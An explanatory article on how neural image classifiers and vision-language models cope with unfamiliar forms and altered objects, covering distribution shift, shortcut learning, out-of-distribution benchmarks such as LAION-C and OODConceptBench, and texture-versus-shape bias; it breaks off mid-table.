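# How neural networks recognise unfamiliar visual forms and inverted concepts

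## What a network learns when it learns to recognise a bridge

In computing, visual recognition is the task of naming what an image shows. It is usually done by a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using example images. Such networks have matched people on standard tests of object classification, but they also fail where people rarely do, on familiar kinds of objects in unfamiliar forms and on ordinary objects that have been turned over, recoloured or altered. The training distribution is the range of images from which the training examples came, with their relative frequencies. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is very unlikely under the training distribution or absent from it.

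In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell grants that vision systems can label a photo of the Golden Gate "a bridge", then lists other things that people understand as bridges: water bridges, ant bridges, the bridge of one's nose, the bridge of a song, and bridging the gender gap. The news site VentureBeat, reporting on a seminar she gave, added the example of a log between two river shores and said that a model trained on many labelled bridge pictures will detect new bridges but not the log or the ants. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), Mitchell said that a network shown millions of bridges can "never" extend the concept to the gender gap.

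Mitchell uses these examples to illustrate her argument that such networks lack humanlike concepts, but she reports no measurements with any of them. There also seems to be no published test of current models on a set of unusual bridges. The claim that a network would fail to recognise the log as a bridge is therefore a prediction, plausible for some networks and doubtful for others. When Mitchell repeated the bridge example to Communications of the ACM in 2023, she softened her position on a related point, saying she had been surprised that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could solve some analogy puzzles made of letters.

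The examples also differ in how closely they resemble the Golden Gate Bridge. A log has the same layout (a span, two banks, a gap) but no steel, cables or road. A chain of ants has that layout too, but is made of something with its own label. A water bridge looks much like any other bridge but carries a canal. The bridge of the nose shares little more than a ridge between two sides. The gender gap can't be photographed, so no image classifier could be right or wrong about it. Which of these a network should fail to recognise depends on what its training rewarded.

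### How the models learn

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of categories. ImageNet, the collection behind much of the research, supplies 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic until it has one score $z_k$ for each category $k$. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

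$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The training procedure then computes a loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the label a person gave the picture. If the picture shows a bridge and the network gives "bridge" a probability of 0.7, the loss is about 0.36; at 0.1 it is about 2.3. The procedure works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and goes on to the next batch of pictures.

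Detecting a pattern of cables against the sky lowers the network's loss if that pattern appears in pictures labelled "bridge" and seldom elsewhere. The same is true of a strip of water along the bottom of the frame. The training loop makes no reference to spans, banks or crossing.

An image-text encoder does without the fixed list and scores how well a picture matches a phrase. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images from the internet together with their accompanying text. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, the other turns a phrase $t$ into a list $g(t)$ of the same length, and the match between them is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

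$$s(x,t) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

In training, the team took $N$ pairs at a time ($N$ was 32,768), computed the score of every image with every text, and adjusted both networks to raise the scores of the $N$ true pairs and lower the scores of the $N^2-N$ false ones. To use CLIP as a classifier, a person writes a phrase for each candidate, say "a photo of a bridge" and "a photo of a fallen tree", and picks the phrase that scores highest with the image. On ImageNet, this method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

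The same person could also try "a log serving as a bridge", which a fixed list of labels would not allow. The score for that phrase may not reflect anything about *serving*, however. The loss falls whenever the true text outscores the other texts in the batch, and the words "log" and "bridge" may be enough for that.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a question and answers in words. It typically joins an image encoder to a language model. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, for example, pairs the image encoder ViT-H-14 with the language model Llama3.1-8B, according to a table in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026). The encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called features. Connecting layers convert these into a form that the language model can process along with the words of the question. The language model then produces the answer piece by piece, with each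 piece depending on the features, the question and the answer so far.

The language half has already learned a great deal from text, so it can complete "the bridge carries a road over a..." without a picture. A model's prior is what it predicts about a subject before it uses the image. The prior helps the model recognise an ordinary bridge in a murky photograph, but it can cause errors when the bridge is strange, even if the photograph is sharp.

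### Error on familiar and unfamiliar images

Write $P$ for the training distribution, taken over pairs of an image $x$ and its correct label $y$, and $f(x)$ now for the category that a classifier picks. The expected error on $P$ is the probability of a wrong answer on a random pair from $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,f(x)\neq y\,]$$

Researchers estimate the expected error $R_P(f)$ by holding back some of the images they collected and testing on those. For a test distribution $Q$, the expected error $R_Q(f)$ is defined the same way, with $Q$ in place of $P$.

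Suppose one picture in a thousand in $P$ shows a log bridge, and a classifier mislabels every log bridge and labels everything else correctly. Then $R_P$ is 0.001, an accuracy of 99.9%. Now let $Q$ be a forest walker's album in which half the pictures show log bridges. The same classifier has an error of 0.5 on $Q$. If $P$ contains no log bridges, $R_P$ does not depend on how the classifier labels them.

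A guarantee requires a limit on how far $Q$ departs from $P$. If no pair is more than $W$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then $R_Q \le W \cdot R_P$. In the forest album, $W$ is 500 if the pictures of logs are of the same sort in both collections, so the bound is 0.5, which is exactly the classifier's error. For a form that $P$ lacks, no finite $W$ exists and the inequality gives no bound. Testing on more held-out images from $P$ would not help, because it only makes the estimate of $R_P$ more precise.

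Real models with the same score on one set of images can score differently on others. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, was much more robust than ImageNet-trained classifiers of equal ImageNet accuracy. The comparison is not a pure case of equal $R_P$, because ImageNet was not CLIP's own training distribution.

How a classifier should behave depends on how $P$ and $Q$ differ. Under covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for any given image stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) writes this as $P^{tr}(X)\neq P^{te}(X)$ with $P^{tr}(Y|X)=P^{te}(Y|X)$, where *tr* means training and *te* means test. A classifier that has learned "bridge" from steel and stone bridges faces covariate shift when it is tested on a log bridge, because "bridge" is still the correct label. Under semantic shift, the test contains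 categories that the training labels did not include. A classifier trained only on "suspension bridge", "arch bridge" and "drawbridge" has no correct label for a pontoon bridge.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) observe in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that covariate shift mostly tests whether a model still answers correctly, whereas under semantic shift the model should make no prediction. Their example is a food classifier that should reject a user's selfie rather than label it as a dish. A plain classifier cannot do this unaided, because softmax divides a total probability of one among the listed categories and leaves nothing for "none of these". *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, with an unknown category such as a bicycle as an example of semantic shift and familiar categories at night as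 an example of covariate shift. The two can also occur together, as they would with a pontoon bridge at night.

The line between them depends on the list of labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that beach and snow, which might be backgrounds in other datasets, are labels in ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Mitchell's ants raise the same difficulty, and anyone who wants to count answers like "ant" as failures has to settle the correct label first. If the people who label the test would write "bridge" under the picture, the ants are a case of covariate shift and "ant" is an error, but if they would write "ant", the classifier was right.

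### Shortcuts

A network can do well on $P$ by using a feature that has little to do with the category. According to VentureBeat, Mitchell and her colleagues examined a network that sorted photographs into "animal" and "no animal", and found that it had learned to detect blurred backgrounds. In the training photographs of animals, the animal was in focus and the background was blurred, while the other photographs had no blurry parts. Blur was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label correct. The network would presumably have labelled a lizard on sharply focused gravel "no animal" and a vase in front of a blurred background "animal".

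The detail about blur rests on that news report, but work by the same circle of researchers documents the broader pattern of reliance on background. Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, trained a network to tell chairs from dalmatians, using 30 training and 30 test pictures of each, and it reached an average accuracy of 94%. They then traced individual decisions backwards through the layers, dividing the credit for each score among the nodes that contributed to it, down to individual pixels. From a visual inspection that they call subjective, they judged that the network had classified 5 of the 60 test pictures correctly mainly because of the background. Landecker (2014), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision*, a dissertation from Mitchell's group, applies the same tracing to animal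 photographs and shows some correct "animal" answers for which the evidence appears to lie in background pixels. These were small networks of an older design, and 5 in 60 is no estimate for current models, but the tracing does establish that a network can classify a picture correctly by relying on the background.

Ordinary testing can fail to reveal which rule a network has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a toy problem. Each training image contains either a star at the top right or bottom left, or a moon at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two classes perfectly, both in these images and in new ones from the same distribution: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A standard network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when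 the experimenters moved the shapes to other places. Testing with shapes of random sizes would have exposed a network that counted pixels.

Two rules that both have zero error on $P$ can disagree only on images to which $P$ gives no probability, so a test must include such images to tell the rules apart. Which images it needs depends on the rule being tested, since moving the shapes makes the location rule fail but does not affect the pixel-counting rule.

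Geirhos and colleagues also describe failures outside toy problems. Networks misclassified a cow because it was standing on a beach, and a captioning network described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from several hospitals but poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions. Animals also use unintended cues. Rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze were smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the networks do generalise, but not in the direction people intended.

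A bridge classifier that relies on cables and water should not only miss the log but also detect bridges where there are none, for instance in a harbour full of masts and rigging. A tester who collects only odd bridges will not see these false positives.

### Ways to invert a familiar thing

A bridge can be made of logs or ants rather than the usual material. An experimenter can instead keep the familiar object and reverse something about it. We call the result an "inverted concept", though this is not an established technical term. The term covers operations that place quite different demands on a model.

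Turning the picture upside down rotates it by 180 degrees, which moves the pixels without changing their colours. Reversing the brightness, as in a photographic negative, replaces each pixel value $v$, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with $255-v$. Repeating either operation restores the original, so no information is lost. The correct label also nearly always stays the same, although a handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when rotated. If accuracy falls, the cause is therefore what the network learned to respond to.

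When an object's expected feature is changed, as in a dog with five legs or a suspension bridge with no cables, its category stays the same, but a model's prior now favours the wrong answer to a question about that feature. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) is a set of test questions for VLMs based on such images. Each question asks about the one anomalous element in an image without hinting that anything is odd. One of the four answers matches the picture and the other three fit common sense, so a model that answers from its prior will tend to choose one of those three.

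A relation holds between two or more things, and each thing fills a role in it. On an ordinary bridge a road crosses water, but where a bridge carries a canal over a road, the roles are swapped and $\text{crosses}(\text{road},\text{water})$ becomes $\text{crosses}(\text{water},\text{road})$. Mitchell points out that "bridge" can be written as a property of the Golden Gate, as an object with properties of its own, or as a relation that ties the Golden Gate to San Francisco and Marin County. A classifier's labels record only the property. Pictures of both kinds of bridge are correctly labelled "bridge", so a classifier can get both right even if nothing inside it distinguishes what runs on top from what runs below.

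## How to tell whether an image is new to a model

A picture of a log bridge may be out-of-distribution for one model and not for another, depending on the images each was trained on. Researchers can settle the question for an ImageNet classifier because its training photographs and their 1,000 labels are public. They can pick a category that is missing from the list, or alter the test pictures in a way that nobody altered the training pictures.

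In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) degraded photographs in twelve ways, including blur, reduced contrast, rotation and random noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 everyday categories such as "dog" and "boat". Three ImageNet-trained networks did the same task. People were more accurate than the networks on almost every kind of degradation, even though they can't have seen many of them before. Under strong noise, one network, ResNet-152, classified nearly every picture as "bottle".

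The team then trained new networks on degraded photographs. A network trained on one kind of degradation beat people on that kind by a wide margin, but this training rarely improved its performance on other kinds and sometimes worsened it. Uniform noise, which adds a random amount within fixed limits to every pixel, looks to a person much like salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels fully black or white. Yet a network trained on either performed close to chance on the other.

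More variety in training did not solve the problem. Two further networks were trained on eight kinds of image, with one type of noise left out. They did well on all eight, but recognised only about 11 to 14% of pictures with the noise they hadn't been trained on. Random guessing gives 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the number of possible distortions is unlimited, so nobody can train a network on all of them.

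These networks are old, but the experiment's design is still instructive. The experimenters built the training sets themselves, so unlike most people who test current models, they knew exactly which noise each network had never seen.

### When the training set is the web

ImageNet-C, released in 2019, made this sort of test standard. It consists of ImageNet test photographs with added noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage, none of which ImageNet's training pictures were supposed to contain. Researchers later began to train models on web images, such as those in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million online images with captions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched this collection for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with similar damage. A model trained on LAION may therefore do well on blurry test images because it can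 handle unfamiliar damage or because its training data included blurry images, and an ImageNet-C score can't distinguish between these explanations.

Novel categories are no easier to find. Web captions are free text, so there is no list of categories to check. LAION probably contains some log bridges, perhaps under captions that mention neither logs nor bridges. For many models, outsiders can't search the training data at all, because most mainstream VLMs are closed or their makers release only the weights (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *OODBench*).

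Where the training data are public, researchers can at least measure how close they come to a test image. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured the similarity $s$ of two images as the cosine between the lists of numbers that an existing CLIP model produced for them. For a test image $t_i$ and a training set $\mathcal{D}$, the similarity of the nearest neighbour is

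$$s_i(\mathcal{D})=\max_{x\in\mathcal{D}} s(t_i,x)$$

The main test set was ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of ImageNet's categories. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of the sketches correctly when the nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the similarity was close to 1, meaning that LAION contained practically the same drawing. About 3.1% of the sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

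This correlation doesn't establish that the neighbours cause the success. A conventional drawing of a cat may be easy to recognise and also common online. The team therefore removed the neighbours and trained again. They took a version of LAION with about 200 million images, added ImageNet's training pictures, and then deleted every LAION image that came closer to some test sketch than any ImageNet picture did:

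$$\text{delete } x \text{ if } s(t_i,x) > s_i(\text{ImageNet}) \text{ for some } i$$

The rule deleted 8.3 million images. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest classified 44.78% of the sketches correctly, compared with 50.21% before the deletion. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would expect about 14% from a model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, based on the trend among ImageNet-trained models. So the close neighbours explain about 5 of the 36 percentage points by which CLIP exceeded that expectation.

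However, if the test image was a sketch of a dog, the deletion removed similar sketches of dogs but left in sketches of cats and chairs. Several of the same researchers later removed the whole style. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions, meaning drawings and other depictions, and used it to extract 57 million natural images from LAION-400M. A CLIP model trained only on these did significantly worse on renditions. They attribute CLIP's original success on renditions to "domain contamination", which means that the training set contains the test style even if it doesn't contain the test pictures.

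The two results are consistent, because a model can apparently do without close copies of a test image if it has seen other objects in the same style, but does worse if it has never seen that style. If the same held for materials, deleting every image of a log bridge from a training set would do little harm as long as images of rope bridges, stone slabs and fallen trees remained, but no one seems to have tried this.

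Nearest-neighbour similarity does not measure how often a concept occurs, because one near-identical picture gives a high similarity and ten thousand loosely related pictures may not. Neither pruning study counted the occurrences of each concept, so neither shows how many are needed. They do indicate that the total number of images is a poor guide, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues discarded the half of their 200 million images that least resembled the test pictures without losing accuracy. Counting words in captions would be a rough substitute for counting pictures, since a caption containing "bridge" may belong to a photograph of a card game.

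### Distortions designed for web-trained models

Li and colleagues returned to the 2018 approach and invented distortions that should be rare on the web. LAION-C applies six of them, at five strengths each, to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, producing about 131,000 test images. This is pure covariate shift because the distortions change how an image looks but not its correct label, so a picture of a dog rebuilt from tiles is still labelled as a dog.

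The table describes the distortions and gives the percentage accuracy of a large CLIP-type model trained on LAION and then on ImageNet. The last column gives its accuracy after further training on over 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the same distortions.

| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 45.2 | 80.6 |
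| Vertical lines | Bent vertical line segments replace its surfaces | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Segments and colour channels shift under horizontal lines | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring cells of a grid become lighter and darker | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping squares, circles and stars cover it | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Patches of other images cover it | 24.6 | 67.4 |

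The further training shows that the distorted pictures still contain enough information for a correct answer. It also matches the 2018 finding that training on the exact distortion makes a very large difference.

Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new to web-trained models. First, they easily found images in LAION that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. Second, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of image features across whole collections, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C but only about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Third, models did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. This third piece of evidence is weak, because an image can be hard to recognise without being new. Photographs taken in thick fog, for example, are hard for everyone but common on the web.

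Nineteen people classified LAION-C images in 11,400 trials. The best of 58 models matched the best person on the mosaic, glitched and vertical-line pictures, and did far better on the other three distortions. Older networks such as ResNets remained well behind people on those first three, and people still beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. Time pressure is unlikely to explain the change since 2018, because these participants had 2.5 seconds to look instead of 0.2. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the top performer for each distortion comes from 58 models but only 19 people.

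Equal accuracy did not mean equal mistakes. Error consistency measures how far two observers succeed and fail on the same pictures:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 80%, $\kappa$ is 0.375. On LAION-C, $\kappa$ between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, no higher than for older models on earlier tests. Li and colleagues suspect that the models exploit background pixels, among other cues.

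LAION-C is good evidence that web-trained models can recognise objects despite some distortions that were probably not in their training data. It has little bearing on the log bridge, because the distorted objects are ordinary.

### A test built from unusual concepts

In October 2026, Luo, Yang and colleagues published OODConceptBench in *What Remains OOD?*. The benchmark tests unusual concepts instead of damaged pictures. They wrote 560 short phrases, 80 in each of seven groups: things affected by the passage of time, fictional or synthetic things, culturally specific things, fine-grained textures, unusual environments, unusual viewpoints or scales, and pictures in which written text conflicts with what is shown. They used web searches and image generators to get pictures for the phrases, then applied three filters to 46,833 of them.

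Each filter used scores from the same model, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32.

1. Remove images that score too close to ImageNet's 1,000 common categories. This left 34,963.
2. Remove images too close to a set of 200 references for rarer things, derived from ImageNet-21K. This left 30,752, the full test set.
3. From the full set, select images whose score with their own phrase is below 0.3031. This gave 14,285, the hard subset.

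The test then asks, for each model $m$, image $x$ and assigned phrase $a$, whether the similarity score exceeds a threshold:

$$s_m(x,a)>\tau_m$$

If it does, the image counts as recognised. If not, Luo and colleagues treat the concept as out-of-distribution for that model on that image.

Each model needs its own threshold, $\tau_m$, because their raw scores are on different scales. The team took 2,000 background images, 500 each from one collection of handwritten digits, one of pets and two of common objects. They scored each image against the 553 phrases that still had pictures in the full set and kept its highest score. They then sorted these 2,000 scores from low to high and set $\tau_m$ to the 1,901st, since $\lceil 2001\times 0.95\rceil=1901$. This guarantees that a new background image from the same mixture has a probability of at most 100/2001, just under 5%, of exceeding the threshold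 for any of the phrases.

Luo and colleagues tested 37 models. EVA02-L/14, a model from 2023, scored highest on both the hard subset (59.6%) and the full set (79.8%). The average scores on the hard subset by year of release were 22.8% for 2021, 48.4% for 2022, 41.1% for 2023, 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025. The researchers conclude that later models do not necessarily recognise more of these concepts.

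Averaged over all models, the hard-subset score was lowest for fine-grained textures, at 24.6%, and highest for fictional or synthetic things, at 68.9%. Something that doesn't exist can evidently be easier to match with its phrase than a real texture. Progress was also uneven, as recognition of culturally specific things on the full set fell from 77.8% for the 2021 models to 66.2% for the 2025 models.

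### How far to trust those scores

The 5% guarantee limits false alarms on digits, pets and common objects, but the test doesn't measure whether the model would choose the right phrase for an image. Suppose $\tau_m$ is 0.30 and a photograph of a log bridge scores 0.29 with "a log bridge" and 0.22 with every other phrase. The model would choose the right phrase, yet the test would record a failure. If the photograph scored 0.31 with "a log bridge" and 0.35 with "a fallen tree", the test would record a success, although the model would choose "a fallen tree".

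The team selected the hard images with a single model, ViT-B/32, which is also among the 37 models tested. Its threshold is 0.2949, and every hard image scored below 0.3031 with it, so it could recognise only those that scored between the two numbers. These made up 15.0% of the hard images, a result that reflects the filter more than the concepts. All five of the 2021 models are OpenAI CLIP models, and three are versions of ViT-B/32, including the filtering model itself. The low average for 2021, and so part of the large rise in 2022, follows from how the team chose the images.

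The other yearly averages also depend on which models they include. Two of the 16 models in the 2023 group hardly work on this test, with hard-subset scores of 0.5% and 10.6%. Without them, the 2023 average rises to 46.2%, and the dip after 2022 shrinks from about 7 percentage points to 2. The 2024 group has three models and the 2025 group four, each from a single family. The averages show no steady gain by year, but they can't establish that progress has stalled, and Luo and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive.

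Those two weak models belong to a series labelled S, M, L and XL in order of increasing training scale. Recognition on the full set rises from 1.3% for S to 25.1% for M, 69.1% for L and 79.4% for XL. This rise may not be due to concept frequency alone, although larger training sets contain more examples of nearly every concept. The S model's threshold was 0.58, while all but one of the other models had thresholds below 0.4. The S model gave high scores even to digits and pets paired with unrelated phrases, so its problem goes well beyond rare concepts. The L and XL models also divide images into finer patches than S and M do.

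All 37 models did worse on the hard subset than on the full set, including models unrelated to the one that filtered it. Luo and colleagues take this as confirmation that the hard concepts are hard in general, but mislabelled images could also explain it. The manual review removed unusable files but left the assigned phrases as they were, with "ordinary retrieval noise" still in the collection. If a search for a bridge of ants returned a picture of an empty garden, that picture would score low with its phrase and could pass into the hard subset, where a good model should also give it a low score. The share of web-search images rises from 47.5% in the full set to 62.3% in the hard subset. Mislabelling would produce this rise, but so would generated images looking more like their phrases. People could distinguish between the two explanations for the low scores by checking whether each hard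 picture shows what its phrase describes.

Small changes to the filters can also greatly change which images are in the hard subset. When the team moved the first filter's threshold by up to 5% in either direction, the subset ranged from 4,967 to 16,786 images. In the worst case, only 35% of the images in either the old or the new subset were in both.

Finally, all 37 models are image-text encoders, although Luo and colleagues call them vision-language models. In a chat model, the language model receives the image features instead of a single similarity score, and those features could still contain enough information for a correct answer when the score is just below $\tau_m$. The test includes no model newer than 2025, so it does not rank the chat models of 2026.

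### Questions in place of scores

OODBench, which appeared in February 2026, tests models that answer in words. Its roughly 40,000 yes-or-no questions cover whether things are present, how many there are, and what follows from that. Nobody can list the categories that a web-trained model has seen, so Lin and colleagues reject unseen categories as a basis for the test and ask whether training is likely to have linked an object firmly to its name. They count an object as out-of-distribution if it is incidental to the scene or appears in an unusual form. The log bridge would qualify because of its form, and an ordinary mug at the edge of a wedding photograph would qualify because it is incidental.

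To find such cases, the team used models trained like CLIP. In theory, an ideally trained model of this type gives an image $x$ and a description $c$ a score that rises and falls with their pointwise mutual information, apart from a constant that depends on the image:

$$\text{PMI}(x,c)=\log\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

The quantity is high if the description goes with the image much more often than chance, and low if the image makes the description little more likely. The wedding photographer's caption will seldom mention the mug. Lin and colleagues compared the selections of several models and had people check the results. Images that all the models flagged became the hard part of the test (about 18,000 items), and those on which the models disagreed became the easier part (about 22,000).

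This avoids some weaknesses of OODConceptBench, because several models selected the items and people checked the results. Lin and colleagues report that ten VLMs did notably worse on these items, even when the categories were common. But these failures don't quite show novelty, since the web contains millions of photographs with mugs at the edges. A VLM may overlook a mug because it is small or half hidden, or because training did little to make the model attend to such things. A failure on an unusual form is better evidence about the log bridge, but a single score for the whole test combines both kinds of failure.

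### Responses inside a classifier

Researchers can also look for signs of novelty in the network itself, without access to the training images. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, tried this with two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They used 100 images from each of five categories: three that ImageNet includes (cats, dogs and cars) and two that it doesn't (microscopy images and rangoli, which are South Asian decorative patterns made from geometric and floral shapes).

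For each picture they recorded the activations in the layer just before the final scores, 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50 and 1,280 in MobileNetV2, and rescaled them to add up to one. Call the result $P_x$. Averaging the activations over a concept's pictures and rescaling in the same way gives a typical pattern $Q_c$. The distance of a picture from the typical pattern is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (in practice with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero):

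$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_x\|Q_c)=\sum_k P_x(k)\log\frac{P_x(k)}{Q_c(k)}$$

Pictures of cats, dogs and cars stayed fairly close to the typical patterns for their own concepts. Rangoli and microscopy pictures lay substantially further from theirs, so the networks responded less consistently to different examples of the same unfamiliar thing. The labels for these pictures also varied more. In ResNet-50, the most common label covered 22% of the rangoli pictures and 15% of the microscopy pictures. In MobileNetV2, the figures were 14% and 12%. More than 75% of the cat pictures received some kind of cat label.

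The contrast in labels comes partly from how they were counted. Ponde and colleagues merged ImageNet's many dog breeds into "dog" and did the same for cats and cars, but could not do this for rangoli. The wider spread of activations might also come from the variety of the pictures rather than their novelty, since two rangoli can differ more in colour and layout than two cats do. A familiar category with equally varied pictures would have been a useful control. Ponde and colleagues call their findings indicative rather than conclusive.

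They also applied the measure within single categories. Pictures of sleeping and standing cats were nearly the same distance from the typical sleeping cat, whereas pictures of Turkish roads were clearly further from the typical Indian road than pictures of other Indian roads were. The road pictures came from two separate datasets, so the distance could reflect different cameras as well as different countries. The divergence is a single number and doesn't identify which features of the pictures produced it.

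## Texture, outline and the arrangement of parts

An ordinary photograph of a stone bridge shows the bridge's texture (the repeating detail of a surface, such as bark or brickwork), its outline and the arrangement of its parts. A network could label the photograph correctly using any of these. To find out which features a network responds to, experimenters change one feature of a familiar object at a time, mostly one of these three.

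### Recognition from small patches

Most older experiments used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture and combine the results over larger and larger areas. The later layers could therefore respond to a whole outline, and many researchers believed they did. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, reported that networks trained on natural photographs develop a human-like sensitivity to shape.

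But a classifier can do well on ImageNet without any access to overall form. A BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 in which no unit responds to a square more than 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in a picture that is typically 224 pixels wide. It computes evidence $e_k$ for each category $k$ from each small patch $x_i$, and averages over the $M$ patches:

$$z_k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e_k(x_i)$$

The score is an average over patches, so a patch's position doesn't affect it. Even so, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that the BagNet with 9-pixel patches ranked the correct label in its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs. The figure was 86.4% with 33-pixel patches and 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50.

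Such a classifier would fail when a familiar shape is made of an unfamiliar material. Suppose 60 of 100 patches show masonry, and each gives evidence of 5 for "bridge" and 1 for "log", while the other 40 give none for either. Averaged over all 100 patches, the scores are 3.0 for "bridge" and 0.6 for "log". If the same arch were covered with bark, and each of the 60 patches gave 1 for "bridge" and 5 for "log", the scores would swap even though the arch's shape was unchanged.

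BagNets establish only that this strategy works on ImageNet. Whether an ordinary network uses it is a separate question.

### Swapped surfaces and scrambled silhouettes

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. They gave these to VGG-19, a 19-layer ImageNet classifier. Its top label matched the outline for 5 pictures, the surface for 4, and neither for the remaining 31, including an aeroplane with the fur of an otter, which it labelled "hatchet".

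A later paper from the team, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises this result by saying that the networks classified such pictures by texture, but the original figures are less clear-cut. VGG-19 gave the surface's label a higher probability than the outline's label for 23 of the 40 pictures. The outline's label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects, compared with 3 of the 20 animals.

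Other materials caused worse failures. Baker and colleagues showed VGG-19 and an older network, AlexNet, 40 line drawings and photographs of 20 glass figurines, and neither network's top label was right for any of them. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass polar bear "can opener". It did much better on solid black silhouettes, with the correct label among its top five for 20 out of 40. But that number fell to 7 when the team made the same figures white on black, and to 9 when they made them red on white. VGG-19's top five labels for a red cannon included "fire engine".

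The silhouette results suggested that the network used some information about form. To find out what kind, the team took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly and rearranged their parts, leaving most of the local edges intact. The network's top five labels still included the correct one for five of the six, and "sweatshirt" for the sixth, a shirt. People who viewed the scrambled figures for one second named 23% of them, compared with 97% of unscrambled ones. The team also added sawtooth edges to the same six silhouettes, which changed the local edges but kept the overall shape. The network then classified none of them correctly, while people had no difficulty.

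Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks use local pieces of contour but have no access to global shape. "No access" is a strong claim to base on six pictures. The arrangement also had some effect, since the network gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability, on average, before the scrambling as after it.

### Cue-conflict images

Silhouettes and line drawings look so different from the photographs in ImageNet that a network may fail on them for that reason alone. Geirhos and colleagues therefore created more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture indicate different objects. They used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the textures of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images in 16 categories. All four tested networks classified every source picture correctly. The best-known example is a cat with elephant skin, which ResNet-50 labelled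 "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

Shape bias summarises the answers to such pictures. Let $N_{\text{shape}}$ be the number of answers that match the outline and $N_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the surface:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Here are invented answers from two networks to five pictures.

| Outline | Surface | Network A | Network B |
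|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Elephant | Elephant | Oven |
| Car | Clock | Clock | Bottle |
| Boat | Chair | Boat | Boat |
| Bear | Bottle | Bottle | Knife |
| Aeroplane | Clock | Dog | Bird |

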